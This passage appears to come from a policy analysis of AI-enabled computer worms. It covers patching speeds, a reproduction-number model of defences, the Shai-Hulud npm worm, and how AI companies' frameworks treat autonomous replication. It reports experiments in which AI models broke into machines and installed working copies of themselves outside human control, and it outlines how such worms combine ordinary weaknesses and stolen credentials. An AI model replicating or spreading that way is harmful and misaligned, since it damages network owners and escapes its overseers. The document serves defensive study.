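In the study's summary, the median forecast for when AI would reach the level in the scenario is 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Respondents made these forecasts before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative.

No exploit that Anthropic has described meets every condition for an elite exploit. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD gave full remote control without any action by a user, but far fewer than ten million machines run FreeBSD. Windows is common enough, but the eight ways the model found to gain the highest level of control on it work only for someone who already has some access. Expert teams with large budgets obtained these results, whereas the scenario concerns hackers of moderate skill.

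Access matters as much as ability. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations. It released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public, but suspended it in June 2026 after an order from the US government. By November it was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind. AI may reach the technical level years before the median forecasts, but the scenario also requires that moderately skilled people can use it freely. Nobody appears to have run a trial to find out whether a quarter of them would succeed.

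Data on real misuse suggest that AI already helps less skilled attackers, though rarely with anything like a worm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each by the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28).

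Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, which is the part of an attack most like a worm's spread. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase in risk. Their data also exclude anyone who used an open-weight model, and the maker of an AI worm would probably use one.

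### Worms that spread without elite exploits

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to that developer's own packages, which other developers then installed. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. A second version in November infected hundreds more and tried to delete the user's files if it could not steal anything useful.

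Shai-Hulud did not exploit a coding mistake. It spread when developers installed packages, which they do routinely and often automatically, and it needed only an ordinary user's permissions. It clearly shows that a worm can spread widely without a sophisticated exploit. It is weaker evidence about damage, because it mainly stole data and was far less destructive than NotPetya. But NotPetya's makers also began by compromising a trusted software supplier, so a worm that spread as Shai-Hulud did could carry a more destructive payload.

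The worm that Guan and colleagues built also had no elite exploit, but it copied itself to 20 of 33 machines through weak passwords, careless settings and published flaws. Several ordinary weaknesses can together replace one elite exploit. If each of ten weaknesses is present on 10% of machines, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of machines have at least one. A worm that could use any of the ten would have more targets than EternalBlue did in 2017, when by one estimate about a fifth of the world's computers ran a version of Windows that it could affect.

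Guan and colleagues also argue that worms that tailor their own attacks could make small organisations targets too. Skilled attackers have always been able to tailor an attack to one organisation, but the labour was expensive, so they concentrated on valuable targets. A worm that does this work on stolen computing power costs its maker nothing for each further victim. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that experts disagree about how alarming this is.

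These cases suggest that the supply of elite exploits is the main limit on worms that infect huge numbers of machines before anyone can react. WannaCry reached 230,000 machines in seven hours, while Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a small network with no defenders. A slower worm can spread without an elite exploit if it survives long enough, so its main limit is how quickly defenders find and remove it.

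### Finding flaws in order to fix them

Developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, but this protects against an attacker only if they fix the flaws that the attacker would use. Suppose they fix 90% of the flaws in a program, and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one is still unfixed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, again 65%. If both sides use similar models and find the same easy flaws first, the attacker's chances are much lower. Halstead and Righetti think automation may make the two searches more alike, but differences in models, prompts and harnesses could still lead them to different flaws.

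A fix also has to pass through several stages, and AI does not speed them all up equally. By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had reported. After review, developers have to write, test and release a patch, and system owners have to install it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American policy institute CSIS, warns that attackers will exploit flaws faster than developers can distribute patches if defenders keep working at human speed.

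Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. The security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. AI can shorten this further. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview produced working demonstrations for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. Flaws of this type usually help only an attacker already on the machine, so they would seldom be enough for a worm to spread.

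Installation is slower, although it has improved. Halstead and Righetti collected these measurements:

| Software | Time taken to install patches |
|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008–14 | Half of users within 15 to 268 days, depending on the program |
| Windows 10, 2020 | 90% within a week |
| Windows, 2021 | 80% to 90% within a month |
| Microsoft Exchange mail servers during attacks in 2021 | 80% within 10 days and over 92% within 23 |

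They found no good recent data on patching speed for widely used software in general, and guess that it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of machines to be patched. Equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, does worse. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 54% of known flaws in such devices during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

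Patching lowers a worm's reproduction number, R, which must stay above one for an outbreak to grow. Suppose a fixed worm has an R of 50 when nobody has installed the patch. If owners patched at the rate seen for Exchange servers, R would fall to 10 after ten days and to about 4 after 23 days, so the worm could still spread. Owners would have to patch more than 98% of machines to stop it. An attacker who is ready on the day the patch is released meets almost no patched machines, and one with a zero-day meets none.

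Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new model with these abilities to favour attackers for the first two weeks to three months. Defenders may start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as developers replace old software with versions they have checked with AI before release. Whether defenders gain overall depends on how many flaws remain for the models to find and how much new software people write.

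Respondents also assessed ways that AI developers could reduce the risk, including keeping the model on the company's servers and training it to refuse dangerous requests, or giving selected defenders unrestricted access four months before releasing the weights openly. The median respondents thought that either would be safer than immediate open release, but they disagreed widely about how much safer. Some doubted that four months would be enough. Given the installation times, that depends mostly on how fast software developers can write patches, since owners of ordinary computers would probably install most of them within weeks.

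### How defences change the reproduction number

Let n be the number of attacks that one copy of a worm makes before someone removes it, f the share of its targets that have a weakness it can use, and c the chance that an attack on such a target produces a running copy. Early in an outbreak,

R = nfc

If each copy of a fixed worm makes 100 attempts, and its exploit always works but only on 5% of machines, R is 5. If each copy of an AI worm makes only ten attempts, but can find a weakness on 80% of machines and exploits it half the time, R is 4.

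Patching a single flaw hurts the fixed worm much more than the AI worm. If owners patch the fixed worm's flaw on nine machines in ten, its R falls to 0.5 and the worm dies out. Even if the AI worm had no other way into those machines, its f would fall only from 80% to 75.5%, and its R to about 3.8. Patching still helps against an AI worm, but owners have to remove many kinds of weakness. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair these weaknesses before an attacker arrives.

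Varied software has a similar drawback. It protects most of a network from a worm with one exploit, but an AI worm can try a different attack on each machine. Variety may still lower c, because the model must handle more unfamiliar systems. It may also make the network less secure if it leaves administrators with more systems than they can maintain.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. It works against an AI worm too, because it doesn't depend on which exploit the worm uses. An AI worm may infect every machine in a segment, so it is more useful to count infected segments than infected machines. If each segment has two permitted connections to others, and the worm has a 40% chance of getting through each, an infected segment infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak ends after about five segments. With three connections per segment,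 the average is 1.2, and the worm can keep spreading. "Zero trust" extends this approach by requiring every machine to verify the sender of each request, even when the request comes from inside the network.

Revoking credentials, or cancelling passwords and tokens that an attacker may have stolen, would have had little effect on Slammer but was the right response to Shai-Hulud, which needed a valid token to publish new copies. After the first outbreak, GitHub announced that publishing tokens would expire within days and that developers would have to confirm their identity in a second way. If the AI worm can reach half of its usable targets only with stolen passwords, revoking those passwords lowers its R from 4 to 2. The accidental outbreak in Guan and colleagues' laboratory, in which copies carried administrator passwords and spread much faster, suggests that the effect could be larger.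 However, revocation has to be quick, because a copy may already have used a stolen password to get in and steal others.

Fast removal works especially well against a slow worm. If the AI worm's ten attempts take five days, removing each copy within a day cuts n to two and R to 0.8. The same removal wouldn't reduce n for a fixed worm like Slammer, which would make its 100 attempts in a fraction of a second.

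Only worms that need to run a model depend on machines with GPUs. Suppose defenders protect all such machines except one, which can support 20 attacks a day no matter how many copies of the worm send it requests. At the same success rate as before, the worm gains eight machines a day in total. If owners clean each machine after ten days on average, the outbreak levels off at about 80 machines, because owners then clean eight a day. Finding the remaining GPU would stop further attacks.

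This defence fails if the copies can send their requests to computers the attacker rents, unless the owner of those computers cuts off access. It will also weaken if models small enough to run on ordinary devices become good enough to carry out an attack. Digital Journal's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) notes that technology companies are racing to build AI into phones, laptops, cars and household devices, which will put suitable hardware in many more places.

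### What companies' safety frameworks cover

Large AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions they will take if a model acquires them. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made progress towards autonomous replication one of the triggers for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", a level of general autonomy at which a model would undergo further tests but would not automatically need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic regarded this level as a step towards several abilities, including replication and automated AI research.

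Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking, such as a plausible and measurable route to severe harm. The new definition of replication excludes harm that depends on abilities tracked elsewhere, such as hacking. A model that spread by breaking into computers would therefore come mainly under cybersecurity, which OpenAI still tracks.

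Halstead and Righetti point out a different gap in Anthropic's policy, whose 2026 version leaves out cyber risk, unlike the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argue that companies should test specifically for the ability to make elite exploits. Anthropic still addresses the risk in other ways. Guru and colleagues describe systems that block prohibited requests, such as help with ransomware, and a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. But a company can change such measures more easily than a published commitment.

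Not everyone agreed that replication deserved less attention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2024 that it had found no decisive barrier to AI agents replicating on a large scale outside human control. Both companies made their changes before the worm experiments of 2026, which give a practical reason to test copying separately from hacking. In Palisade Research's tests, even the oldest Claude model could break in. The newer ones did better because they had improved at installing a working copy, which a test of hacking alone would have missed.
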